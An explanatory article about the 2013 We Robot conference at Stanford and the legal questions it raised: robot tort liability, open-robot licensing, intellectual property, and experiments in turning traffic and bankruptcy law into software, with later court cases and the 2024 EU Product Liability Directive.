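# We Robot 2013: The Stanford Conference on Robotics Law and Policy

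## What was We Robot 2013, and what part did Stanford's Center for Internet and Society play?

We Robot is an annual conference at which lawyers and roboticists discuss papers on the law and policy of robots. It began at the University of Miami School of Law in April 2012. The second meeting, "Getting Down to Business", took place at Stanford Law School on 8 and 9 April 2013 and dealt mainly with robots that companies were already selling or hoped to sell soon. The Center for Internet and Society (CIS), a research centre at the law school, was one of several sponsors but did not found the series. CIS contributed more through its earlier work. Ryan Calo, who chaired the 2013 meeting, had started working on robots as a fellow there, and CIS had held a public panel on robots and the law in 2009.

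### Why lawyers took an interest in robots

Around 2010, robots were moving out of factories and laboratories into places where ordinary people would meet them. Calo (2011) noted in "Open Robotics" that iRobot had sold millions of its robotic vacuum cleaners. Honda predicted, wrongly, that by 2020 it would sell as many robots as cars. Google was developing a driverless car. The Federal Aviation Administration planned to start relaxing its prohibition on civilian drones in 2015, according to press extracts that Stanford CIS collected in April 2013.

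Robot law, the study of how law applies or should change to apply to robots, needs some idea of what counts as a robot. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, suggested as a rule of thumb in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Robots, Law and Society* that a robot can move or act physically on the world, has sensors, and has enough computing power to learn and adjust what it does. The ability to act physically worried Michael Froomkin, the Miami law professor who organised the 2012 meeting. "Robotics today is like the Internet was 25 years ago," Froomkin told Miami New Times in *We Robot 2012 Conference at UM Plans for Violent Machine Uprising* (2012), adding that robots, unlike the Internet, can hurt people.

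Robots' ability to learn posed a separate problem. An announcement of the Miami meeting on the weblog Boing Boing (2011) predicted that robots would behave in ways their designers had not anticipated. It raised the questions of who would then be responsible and which legal constraints engineers should consider while designing a robot. The organisers wanted engineers in the room because of that last question, since a robot's design is already settled by the time of the first accident.

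### From a panel in 2009 to a conference in 2012

The subject was first discussed publicly at Stanford on 12 November 2009, when CIS held a panel called "Legal Challenges in an Age of Robotics". In *Legal Challenges In An Age Of Robotics*, Calo (2009) announced three speakers: Anderson, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo, and Dan Siciliano, faculty director of the law school's Rock Center for Corporate Governance. Calo, then a residential fellow at CIS, moderated the panel. The Rock Center and CodeX, Stanford's centre for computers and law, co-sponsored it.

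*As robots become more common, Stanford experts consider the legal challenges* (Gorlick, 2009) is mainly about liability. Calo feared that a few high-profile lawsuits would turn the public against robots and scare off engineers and investors, leaving the United States behind Japan and South Korea. He wanted the law to give manufacturers immunity "in appropriate circumstances", and noted that defence contractors usually have it when their machines accidentally injure a soldier. Saffo predicted that some company would go bankrupt because of "a little bot that goes out of control".

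A tort is a civil wrong, such as carelessly injuring someone, for which the victim can sue for compensation. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies even if the defendant was careful. Foreseeability means that a reasonable person could have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred. Gorlick's article gives the example of a robot that drowns an elderly woman in the bath it was programmed to give her. In a negligence case, her family would have to show that the maker, or whoever programmed the robot, took too little care and could have anticipated this kind of harm. Under strict liability, the maker's care would be no defence, though a family suing over a defective product would still have to prove the defect. Foreseeability is the hardest of these ideas to apply to a robot that learns, because its makers may not know in advance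 what it will do.

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist in the audience, doubted that any of this called for special law. In Princeton CITP's *Robots and the Law*, he argued that Google's data centres already had important effects in the world and behaved in ways their makers could not always predict, so robots would extend the legal problems of existing technology, not create new kinds. He also dismissed talk of robots as beings as mostly a distraction. Calo, replying beneath the post, agreed that robot rights could wait but thought that people's tendency to see robots as beings mattered now, because someone who brings home a machine that seems able to watch and judge has fewer chances to be alone, which is a loss of privacy whatever the machine records. This was a good answer on privacy, but it did not address Felten's point about autonomy, which anyone who wanted separate liability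 rules for robots still had to answer.

Calo worked on both subjects at CIS. He had come to the law school in 2008 from the firm Covington & Burling and ran the centre's Consumer Privacy Project. In Robohub's podcast *The law with Ryan Calo* (2010), he discussed how liability rules affect the progress of robotics and how robots affect privacy. On 27 October 2011, CIS held a sequel to the 2009 panel, on artificial intelligence. Calo moderated again (*Artificial Intelligence*, Calo 2011), and the speakers included Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa.

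Within weeks Calo was publicising a new conference in Miami on the CIS blog, and he sat on its programme committee. The call for papers, which Calo (2011) posted in *We Robot*, invited people who design and build robots to talk with people who shape the legal and social structures around them. The stated purpose was to help "set a research agenda".

Accounts of who founded We Robot differ slightly. University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot* credits only Froomkin, while the journalist Wendy Grossman, who has attended nearly every meeting, names Froomkin, Calo and Kerr as co-founders in net.wars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026). Both accounts can be right, because Froomkin chaired the 2012 programme at his own law school, and Calo wrote in *Third Annual Robotics and Law Conference "We Robot"* (2014) that he, Froomkin and Kerr had put on the conference for three years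 with a committee of law scholars and roboticists. According to Grossman, they wanted lawyers and engineers to think "early and long" about the conflicts ahead.

According to We Robot's video archive, the Miami meeting of 21 and 22 April 2012 had sessions on automated law enforcement, injuries caused by "sophisticated robots", legal rights for social robots, robotic interrogation and criminal responsibility for killings by autonomous weapons.

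### Who did what in 2013

For the second year, the committee chose a narrower theme. In his call for papers, published in Boing Boing's *Call for papers*, Calo asked about "the immediate commercial prospects of robotics", giving personal robots, drones, driverless cars, telepresence and robotic surgery as examples. Proposals were due by 18 January 2013, and the topics listed in Legal Scholarship Blog's *Robotics and the Law* (2012) included professional malpractice, the calculation of damages, federal regulatory approval, tax and employment. The organisers also wanted demonstrations of commercial robots, or of research relevant to whether robots would sell.

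The official event page, Stanford Law School's *We Robot* (2013), lists CIS as one of five sponsors. The others were the Rock Center, Microsoft, the law firm Ropes & Gray and AUVSI, a trade association for makers and users of uncrewed vehicles. Legal Scholarship Blog's statement that CIS "hosts" the conference overstates the centre's part. Calo chaired the programme committee, but he had by then moved to the University of Washington School of Law and kept only an affiliation with CIS. Froomkin, Kerr and Siciliano sat on the committee with two roboticists, Bill Smart of Oregon State University and Leila Takayama of the robotics company Willow Garage.

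Besides sponsoring the conference, CIS helped publicise it. Its blog carried the call for papers, which Hauert (2012) linked to in *Stanford holding second conference on robotics and the law*. Bryant Walker Smith, a resident fellow at the centre, gave a paper on driverless cars and liability. Afterwards, the CIS website hosted a session recording, under the heading *Video from We Robot*, and excerpts from the press coverage. Robohub, a robotics news site, streamed the sessions live and published recordings and written accounts of them.

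Other sponsors also took part in the sessions. Ropes & Gray's Brian Biddinger moderated the panel on intellectual property, and Siciliano and AUVSI's Chris Mailey spoke at the industry roundtable. CIS's role in 2013 was therefore ordinary for a sponsor, but the work of the preceding years, including the panels and the research post, probably helps explain why the conference went to Stanford for its second meeting.

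### Two days at Stanford

Robohub's *We Robot* (2013) lists a programme of five papers, three panels, a roundtable and a robot demonstration. A talk by a television producer closed the first day.

| Session | Speakers or authors | Commentator or moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Panel: Robotics and Intellectual Property | Mark Lemley, Christian Hicks, Julie Samuels | Brian Biddinger |
| Paper: Human Factors in Robotic Torts | Bryant Walker Smith | Josh Blackman |
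| Paper: Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws? | Greg Conti, Woodrow Hartzog | Harry Surden |
| Robot demonstration | Ian Danforth | |
| Talk: Bender's Law | Patric Verrone | |
| Paper: A Licensing Approach to Regulation of Open Robotics | Diana Marina Cooper | Michael Froomkin |
| Paper: The Application of Traditional Tort Theory to Embodied Machine Intelligence | Curtis Karnow | Woodrow Barfield |
| Paper: Risk Management in Commercializing Robots | Stephen Wu | Julie Martin |
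| Robotics Industry Roundtable | Leila Takayama, Chris Mailey, Dan Siciliano | Steve Henn |
| Panel: Designing Values | Ergun Calisgan, AJung Moon, Aneta Podsiadla | Ian Kerr |
| Panel: Off the War Path | Kenneth Anderson, Matthew Waxman, Peter Asaro | Ryan Calo |

More papers dealt with liability than with any other subject. Conti and Hartzog reported an experiment in turning traffic law into software, and the last two panels covered values in design and autonomous weapons. Besides established scholars, the speakers included Karnow, a judge, and Cooper, a third-year law student at Kerr's university (University of Ottawa, 2013).

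Admission was free. "Over 100" people came, according to Declan McCullagh of the technology site CNET, whom Blackman (2013) quoted in *The Threat To Robo-Cars*. The conference aimed to bring the legal and robotics professions together, but Grossman's report for the Open Rights Group, *Cautiously apocalyptic* (2013), described the attendees as mostly lawyers, with one actual robot present.

The robot was a pet-like prototype that Danforth had brought, and it fell asleep during the talk. Danforth proposed selling a cute machine with limited abilities and letting it improve through a central server, so that one robot could pick up a trick another had learned. He forecast that thousands of homes would have new kinds of robot within a year, and that "true AI" would arrive in five years. Grossman was not persuaded. He recalled that John McCarthy, who had worked less than a mile away, once expected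 artificial intelligence to take six months. An audience member asked what data the pet would collect, and the demonstration turned into a discussion of privacy.

Henn, a reporter for the American broadcaster NPR, chaired the roundtable, where people from the industry spoke to the lawyers. Takayama worked for a company that built robots, Mailey worked for the trade association, and Siciliano studied corporate governance. Verrone, a co-producer of the animated series *Futurama* with a legal background, gave a lighter talk, using clips to show how the series had handled robots and the law. The clips are not visible in the recording, "presumably for legal reasons" (Darling, 2013, *We Robot Conference 5*).

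Unlike most academic conferences, We Robot has someone other than the author present each paper. Under the procedure in Calo's 2011 call for papers, a discussant takes at most ten minutes to present and criticise an accepted paper, and the authors have at most five minutes to reply. The discussant then moderates a discussion among everyone present for the rest of the session, so attendees have to read the papers beforehand. Builders showing work in progress, however, presented it themselves. The 2013 programme still paired papers with outside readers, but called them commentators or, in one case, a moderator. Blackman, a law professor at the South Texas College of Law, was the outside reader for Smith's paper. The procedure leaves most of the hour for discussion, but the audience hears a critic's version of a paper before the author speaks.

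### The intellectual property panel

The conference opened with a panel on how much of a robot its maker should keep proprietary, which the robotics researcher Kate Darling summarised in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). Lemley, a Stanford law professor, observed that companies which start with a closed, proprietary product are often first to market but often end up marginal in it. Arduino, which makes small programmable circuit boards, took the opposite approach by publishing its designs and relying on its brand. The panel thought openness suited machines whose uses were not yet fully known, such as household robots, better than surgical arms or factory robots with a settled job. It urged roboticists to resist software patents but found hardware patents harder to dismiss. Samuels, who held the Mark Cuban Chair to Eliminate Stupid Patents at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital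 rights group (EFF, 2013), explained why: "I wish I could say 'ignore patents!' But they won't ignore you." The panel noted that over 60 per cent of the previous year's lawsuits came from firms that made no products of their own. Hicks thought that robots would increasingly have to work with one another, and that a closed system like Apple's could work only for an unusually successful company. He also warned that makers could use the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a United States statute of 1998, to control robots after selling them. The statute forbids people to bypass a technical lock on a copyrighted work, including the software inside a robot. A maker who locks the software can therefore threaten an owner or a rival repair shop that breaks the lock to service the machine or add a function. Even a competitor who only wants to check the robot for patent infringement could be at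 risk.

Hicks based this warning on two court decisions, and other disputes also supported it. EFF (2013) complained in March 2013 that companies had used the DMCA against competitors in toner cartridges, garage door openers and computer maintenance. Appeals courts had rejected the toner and garage-door claims in 2004. But the warning did not depend on makers winning every case, because a small repair business may give in to a threat that would fail in court.

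As of 2026, the law still protects the lock Hicks described, with exceptions. In the chapter *Repair and Intellectual Property*, Aaron Perzanowski calls intellectual property arguably the most powerful tool firms use to limit repair. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can permit particular kinds of lock-breaking. The current permissions, which date from October 2024, cover the diagnosis, maintenance and repair of vehicles and consumer devices, but they do not legalise the sale of lock-breaking tools. For consumer devices, they also do not extend to adding new functions, so the owner of a household robot may break the lock to repair the robot but not to give it new abilities. Several states now require electronics makers to supply parts, tools and manuals to owners and independent repairers.

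## Who pays when a robot causes harm?

At Stanford, Judge Curtis Karnow considered the hardest liability case, a robot that causes an injury nobody could have predicted, and concluded that existing law would probably leave the victim without compensation. At the Miami meeting a year earlier, F. Patrick Hubbard, a professor of tort law at the University of South Carolina, had argued that existing law worked well and would continue to.

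### Karnow's gap in the law

Karnow's argument in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013) depends on a narrow definition of "autonomous". The paper left out drones, armed or unarmed, because they did not meet it. According to Sousa e Silva's review of *Robot Law* (2016), the book in which the paper later appeared, an autonomous robot in Karnow's sense generates its own heuristics, the working rules by which it pursues a goal that people have set. A vacuum cleaner would be autonomous if it worked out its own way of cleaning from experience, but not if it followed a programmed search pattern, however long it ran unattended.

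*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) draws on Karnow to explain why negligence is hard to establish when a robot can learn. If the maker could not foresee what the robot would learn to do, it is hard to call the maker careless. Even if the victim can identify a careless act, that act must also have caused the injury, which may be due more to something the robot encountered after it was sold.

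Strict liability doesn't require proof of carelessness, but it still depends on a form of foreseeability. Courts impose it for activities such as keeping wild animals or using explosives, and only for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. Huberman doubted that using robots belonged among these activities, since many robots should be safer than the people they replace. Claims over defective designs also depend on foreseeability, because American courts often ask whether another design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. Karnow therefore thought both negligence and strict liability "likely insufficient" to hold companies liable for the autonomous robots they sell or use.

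In a 2018 column in Communications of the ACM, Calo imagined such a case. The designers of a self-driving hybrid model give it the goal of saving fuel and allow it to experiment. After about a month, one car learns that it is more efficient to start the day with a full battery. It runs its petrol engine overnight in the garage, and the exhaust kills everyone in the house. The designers had considered crashes and empty tanks, but not carbon monoxide.

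To win a negligence claim, the family's relatives would have to say what a careful designer would have done differently, such as limiting the experiments or testing the car in a simulated garage. The designers would reply that they had no reason to test for a danger nobody had thought of. If the relatives asked the court to treat the car like explosives, they would have to deal with a 1954 Washington decision, cited by Calo, in which the court refused to hold a blasting company liable when the vibrations made mink on a nearby farm eat their young. Calo thinks the company would have had to pay if the vibrations had brought down a building, because people expect that kind of harm from explosives.

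The relatives could also bring three kinds of product liability claim. A manufacturing defect claim would fail because the car left the factory as its designers intended. A failure-to-warn claim would be weak because the maker could hardly have warned buyers about behavior the car had not yet learned. A design defect claim is probably their best option, since a rule keeping the engine off in a closed garage would have cost the maker very little. But they would still have to persuade the court that the danger was foreseeable.

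The answer may depend on how broadly the court describes the danger. Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, points out that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens, and compares two British burn cases. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left lamps beside an open manhole, and children dropped one in and caused an explosion. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so the children's side won. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cement cover fell into a cauldron of molten liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but the injury came from an explosion below the surface, and the worker lost. A court would probably find for the relatives if it described the hybrid's danger as poisoning by exhaust, but it might not if it described the danger as a car teaching itself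 to start its engine at night.

This makes Calo's example less convincing. People had already died after leaving keyless cars running in their garages, so a court could easily decide that an engine that can start itself carries a foreseeable risk of poisoning. A real gap would require a kind of harm that nobody associates with the machine, and it is hard to think of many.

Karnow also suggested how robots might come within ordinary tort law. Designers could give them "common sense", meaning the knowledge and beliefs that most people in a culture share, along with the ability to check and correct their beliefs. A hybrid given the knowledge that exhaust kills people would leave the engine off, and if it did not, the failure would look more like an ordinary defect. People would also get better at predicting robots as they got used to them, so more accidents would be foreseeable, but courts might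 also expect victims to take more care around them.

### Hubbard's defence of existing law

Hubbard's *Sophisticated Robots* (2014), an article based on the Miami paper, defined robots much more broadly, to include robotic vacuum cleaners, cruise control and aircraft autopilots. Courts had dealt with machines like these for decades. In 1949, for example, a federal court in Ohio found the operator of an aircraft "under robot control" negligent for failing to keep a proper lookout. Engineers had mostly used barriers or automatic stops to keep dangerous robots away from people. Hubbard thought this made robots safe but much less useful, and asked whether society was giving up too much for safety.

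Even so, Hubbard opposed fundamental change, whether reformers proposed no-fault schemes to compensate victims or protection for manufacturers from lawsuits. He thought the existing system already balanced safety and innovation fairly. He expected more liability to fall on manufacturers as people did less of the driving. According to Sousa e Silva's summary of the later book chapter, the main difficulty with robots that learn and interact is gathering evidence about what went wrong. Robots could record the relevant data, but this would create privacy problems.

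Hubbard and Karnow therefore disagree about why a robot's unpredictability makes it harder for a victim to win in court. Hubbard thinks the victim mainly lacks evidence, which better records can supply, while Karnow thinks the victim can't show that the harm was foreseeable, which is required to win at all. With a perfect log from the hybrid, the court would know exactly why the engine started, but the log might also confirm that nobody had planned or expected it to start.

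Casey's *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019) takes its name from *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that helps with the first problem. Under it, a court may infer negligence from an accident even when the cause is unknown, which would help a victim who cannot explain a robot's software. It would help less when the robot's actions are known and the dispute is over whether anyone could have expected them.

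Huberman would hold whoever deploys a robot liable for its conduct, much as an employer is liable for an employee's, so courts wouldn't have to ask what the maker could have foreseen. Calo agrees with Hubbard about ordinary crashes, which will make up most robot accidents and which he thinks American courts will handle "just fine". But he also agrees with Karnow that unforeseeable kinds of harm are a real problem, and thinks courts may have to stop using foreseeability to limit liability.

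### What sellers owe after the sale

In "Human Factors in Robotic Torts", Bryant Walker Smith discussed companies whose products are easier to anticipate. He asked whether selling driverless cars places "longer and higher" legal duties on a company, according to a press extract in Stanford CIS's *Rise of robots means rethinking our laws*. Such duties would continue after the sale and demand more of the seller.

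Smith (2013), in *Proximity-Driven Liability*, a working draft from that November, explained why such duties might grow. An influential restatement of American product law, published in 1998, described warning past buyers about newly discovered risks as "daunting" and potentially "crushing". But a company whose cars are connected to the Internet can find their owners, monitor the cars and change the software remotely. Amazon had used similar control in 2009 to delete copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles. Smith thought courts might therefore hold sellers liable for failing to warn owners or update a product. Uncertainty about liability could lead companies to seek even more information and control, which could create further duties.

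This would narrow Karnow's gap. Suppose the maker of the hybrid receives data showing that one car has started running its engine overnight. If the maker does nothing and a second car kills someone by doing the same, the maker can no longer argue that the danger was unforeseeable. The software control that Hicks feared companies would use against repairers could therefore also make those companies liable.

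Blackman, in reply to Smith, worried about the harm delay could do. CNET quoted him as saying that the longer driverless cars take to reach the market, "the more people die". He later wrote that he was fairly sure he had said this in a slightly different context, about delays caused by regulation, but thought the quotation "close enough". He also predicted that headlines about crashes would "set back the movement significantly". His argument against delay assumes that the cars are safer than human drivers from the start, and if they are not, delay may save lives.

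Later events support part of Blackman's prediction. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. But regulators also accused Cruise of withholding video of the accident, so the crash was not the only reason for these decisions. Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project, continued to expand.

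Calo had proposed selective immunity for robot makers, like the protection Congress had given gun manufacturers and Internet service providers. Smith was less sure that Congress should step in. He said he was "fairly agnostic" about a federal law on liability, according to Stanford CIS's *Robot car enthusiasts worry about new threat*.

### Stephen Wu's advice to manufacturers

Stephen Wu, a lawyer, wrote a more practical paper. He considered product liability the biggest issue for robot makers and wanted to help them avoid what he called "angry jurors". According to Kate Darling's account for Robohub, his examples included the Ford Pinto, a car with a vulnerable fuel tank, and Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew over heart risks. Jurors can get angry and award very large sums when they learn that a company has weighed human lives against costs.

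That puts manufacturers in an awkward position, because the law on defective designs often requires this kind of weighing. Wu advised them to do more than the law or industry practice requires, so that a jury can see they took safety seriously. He also recommended keeping good documentation and following helpful technical standards. He thought robot makers might be paying too little attention to hacking, data privacy and unreliable suppliers. Wu's *AI Product Liability Issues and Associated Risk Management* later extended the concern about hacking to whole fleets, because a single defect or cyber attack could affect every copy of a robot and cause accidents across a country at the same time.

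The audience asked what in this was specific to robots. Wu and his commentator, Julie Martin, agreed that the general questions were not unique to robotics, which is close to what Felten had said in 2009. Martin thought, though, that people might react more viscerally to a robot than to another product. Someone else asked whether a company could safely sell cars that were twice as good as human drivers but would still kill some people. Wu replied that makers would talk about the lives saved, which is a sensible public argument but no answer to a family whose relative died because of a defect.

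### Diana Cooper's licence for open robots

Wu's advice depends on the manufacturer controlling its product, which can't be assumed in open robotics, where users may freely change a robot's software or hardware. AJung Moon, writing for Robohub, gives the example of someone who attaches a knife to a robot built from a LEGO kit. A company that might have to pay for harm caused by such changes has a reason to keep its designs closed.

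Cooper proposed an Ethical Robot License to divide responsibility between makers and users. Anyone who used or modified an open robot would accept the licence's terms. Users would register their work in a central database and record later modifications, which would help establish who had changed what. The licence would ban robots with self-defence capabilities and the use of robots as weapons. It would also ban certain police functions, including surveillance, interrogation and executions, and restrict some military uses. Designers would have to make privacy the default setting.

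In the *Robot Law* version, Cooper also follows Calo in proposing certain immunities for makers of open robots and compulsory insurance for owners. In the LEGO example, the maker would be protected, the person who attached the knife would be responsible, and the insurance would be there to pay the victim. Both measures would need legislation. A private licence binds only the people who accept it, so it could not stop an injured passer-by from suing the maker.

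Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur, pointed out during the session that open-source communities value the freedom to use and change technology as they like. This objection is serious because the standard definition of open-source software forbids licences that exclude particular uses, so many developers would not consider Cooper's licence open. Cooper also conceded that it would not stop people determined to break its rules. As Moon argued, it could still influence the much larger number of hobbyists and researchers who have no wish to hurt anyone. In 2022 six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics and Open Robotics, publicly pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. The pledge shares one of Cooper's aims but has no registry or insurance behind it.

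### Courts and legislators since 2013

The best-known American test of these arguments so far is *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

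The case mostly supports Hubbard. The jury used familiar rules on defective design and failure to warn, and divided the blame between the driver and Tesla. The case did not test Karnow's argument, because a distracted driver misusing Autopilot is an easily foreseeable danger. The punitive damages, nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation, are a good example of what Wu feared. The case also showed a weakness in Hubbard's reliance on recorded data, which helps victims only if they can get it. Tesla said it did not have key data from the crash, and an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer.

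The European Union has changed its rules more directly. Member states must write its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 directive still covers older products. Under the new directive, software is a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which almost directly answers Karnow.

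Under these rules, the hybrid owner's relatives would have a strong claim. They would have to prove only that the car was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the deaths, not that the maker was careless. If the technology made that excessively difficult to prove, the court could presume a defect or a causal link that seemed likely. The maker could argue that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, unless national law rules out that defence. But the defence depends on what was scientifically known, not on what the designers thought of, and the danger of running an engine in a closed garage is well known.

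Under the directive, a manufacturer may also be liable for failing to provide a safety update while the product remains under its control, as Smith anticipated. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, counts as a manufacturer, which moves responsibility towards the modifier, as Cooper wanted. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a robot for sale is still liable for defects in that software.

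The United States has no equivalent federal law, so the argument about negligence continues. Veronica Paternolli and Calo applied it to AI agents in a paper for We Robot in 2026. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, considers developers who say they could not have foreseen an injury because an AI agent caused it in a new or obscure way. It argues that accepting this excuse would misplace responsibility. A court that agreed would treat the hybrid as the House of Lords treated the lamp beside the manhole, and would ask whether the designers could have foreseen exhaust poisoning, regardless of how the engine came to be running.

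## Which decisions can be written into a machine?

"Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti, dealt with machines applying the law to people. The researchers asked 52 student programmers to write software that issued speeding tickets. The students all worked from the same record of one drive, but their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every speed reading above the limit.

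### An experiment with speeding tickets

In automated enforcement, software detects breaches of a law and imposes the penalty without a human deciding each case. Speeding looks like an easy offence to enforce this way because it is usually a strict liability offence. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* explains that nobody has to prove the driver meant to speed or even knew they were speeding, so the software only has to compare the car's speed with the limit.

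Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* describes the set-up. The programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point. They received speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius during a drive of about an hour, and a file of realistic speed limits that the researchers had compiled by hand. They worked separately and had two weeks. The researchers told the first group to implement "the letter of the law". For the third group, they prepared a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer checked for accuracy, and explained it in person.

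One choice that made a large difference was how to count offences. A police officer with a speed gun usually takes a single reading, but a car's computer keeps recording. Suppose a car records its speed once a second on a road with a limit of 30 miles per hour. The driver does 33 for five minutes, except for two seconds in the middle when the car slows to exactly 30. That makes 298 readings above the limit. With an invented fine of $100 per ticket, four reasonable-looking programs would produce these bills:

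| Rule in the program | Tickets | Total fine |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket for each reading above the limit | 298 | $29,800 |
| One ticket for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 | $200 |
| The same, but ignoring gaps shorter than ten seconds | 1 | $100 |
| No ticket for less than 5 mph over the limit | 0 | $0 |

None of these programs has a bug. A lawyer would probably reject the first rule as absurd, but a law that only forbids driving faster than 30 does not settle which of the other three to use. Some tolerance also seems fair, because the Prius went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit. A program with no tolerance would have fined a driver who was trying to obey the law.

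The written specification reduced the differences between programs but did not remove them. The researchers concluded that programmers' assumptions had become part of the law the software enforced. They wanted a legislature or enforcement agency to decide such questions in a specification, followed by rigorous testing, and they warned against leaving the work to contractors. According to Kate Darling's report for Robohub, they also suggested a standards body for such systems and wanted the code open to inspection.

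The researchers also concluded that discretion is hard to program, because an officer can decide whether a ticket is deserved after seeing what happened, while a programmer has to anticipate the circumstances. They thought this would be harder still for offences that depend on intent. Hartzog gave another example in Stanford CIS's *Penal code*: police can put more effort into finding stolen vital medical equipment than a stolen iPod, and nobody is close to turning that kind of decision into code. When the researchers asked the students whether they would like to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who wanted a backdoor that would exempt her.

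People at the session asked whether human enforcement, with its errors, bias and corruption, was any better. This is a strong objection, because the discretion that lets an officer excuse a parent rushing to hospital also lets the officer stop some kinds of driver more often than others. Hartzog and Conti replied that imperfect enforcement leaves useful room for judgement. Hartzog was more worried about perfect prevention, such as a car that could not break the speed limit. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues later proposed, in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), that a government which automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep people involved in another.

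Harry Surden, the law professor who moderated the session, pointed out that software was already interpreting law with little notice. The tax program TurboTax contains many judgements about what tax law means, and the American tax authority more or less accepts them. When someone raised YouTube's automatic copyright takedowns, which often remove lawful videos, Surden concluded that appealing against an automated decision should be as easy as making one.

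The experiment cannot show how much real ticketing systems would vary, because the programmers were students with no legal training, the tickets were not real, and the data came from one drive. An agency that sent a commuter hundreds of tickets for one morning would soon receive complaints. Legislators can also settle some of these questions themselves. A Virginia provision on speed cameras, reproduced by the Virginia State Crime Commission (2025), sets the penalty threshold at 10 mph over the limit and caps the fine at $100.

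Even with a fixed threshold, someone must decide how far to trust the sensor. NOTUS's *This Lawyer Spent Years Fighting His $100 D.C. Speeding Ticket* reports a court ruling that the District of Columbia must allow for its cameras' margin of error. A driver recorded at 11 mph over the limit, the bottom of the range for a $100 fine, can now argue for no fine. The District issued 1.9 million tickets in 2025 to drivers recorded at 11 to 15 mph over, so a difference of 1 mph could affect many people.

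### Would a lawyer on the team help?

If the trouble is that programmers don't know the law, they could work with someone who does. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Code-ifying the Law* with 15 small teams. Nine consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Each team had to turn part of the United States Bankruptcy Code into a website for checking whether bankruptcy could cancel a person's debts.

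The passage lists debts that normally survive bankruptcy, including debts from fraud, child support and student loans. A correct program has to handle each debt separately, and courts do not disagree about this. Only two of the 15 programs did this, one from each kind of team. Some programmers thought people could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan. Others wrote programs that showed no more questions once a user reported owing child support, so a user who also had student loans might never learn that bankruptcy could cancel them.

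The law students mostly understood the passage but had trouble explaining it to their partners. The outlines or flowcharts they wrote often didn't make clear what the program should do after a user answered "yes". When one law student noticed the program skipping a question, the programmer replied that any problem must be in the outline. In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student learned how the code worked, repeatedly reviewed the law with the programmer, and wrote the final instructions in a form close to code. This qualifies the West Point researchers' advice about specifications, because a lawyer can understand the law and still write an incomplete specification.

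The passage also contains the vague phrase "undue hardship". Bankruptcy can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause such hardship, and American courts use two different tests for that. None of the teams without a law student noticed that the phrase was ambiguous, and two of them borrowed a definition from disability law. The law students did notice, but five of the six mixed teams made the test stricter so that a computer could apply it. Many of the law students, for example, replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it.

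Afterwards, 15 of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks record their program's answer as the official outcome of a case, but none of the six law students was.

Six mixed teams are too few to show that lawyers make no difference. All the participants were students or recent graduates, and every team finished within four and a half hours. Escher and colleagues think these conditions resemble those at charities and weekend programming events, and they caution against applying the results to companies such as the maker of TurboTax, which have refined their software over decades.

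Language models can now do this kind of translation. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an attempt to use a language model to turn written rules into working code. In a warm-up exercise, the model invented a function that did not exist, which was easy to catch because the code would not run. Three of the four main translations had errors that were much harder to see, because the code ran and looked plausible. One check passed whatever the facts were, and the researchers had accepted it as correct. They found these errors only while preparing the paper. Ready-made functions can also mislead. Wolfram's distance function ignores height, so it gives a distance of zero between a point on the ground and another 400 kilometres directly above it.

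The model dated from January 2024, and the paper says newer ones will translate better. Better translation would have helped most of Escher's teams, since their main mistake was about settled law. But in the speeding example, however good the model is, someone with authority still has to decide whether five minutes at 33 miles per hour is one offence or 298.

### Privacy and public opinion

Privacy by design is the principle that privacy protection should be built into a product from the start and switched on by default. Aneta Podsiadla, who spoke on the "Designing Values" panel, proposed treating it as a product safety standard and asked how regulators could enforce it. The comparison with safety makes sense because buyers cannot see what a household robot records or whether its battery is likely to catch fire.

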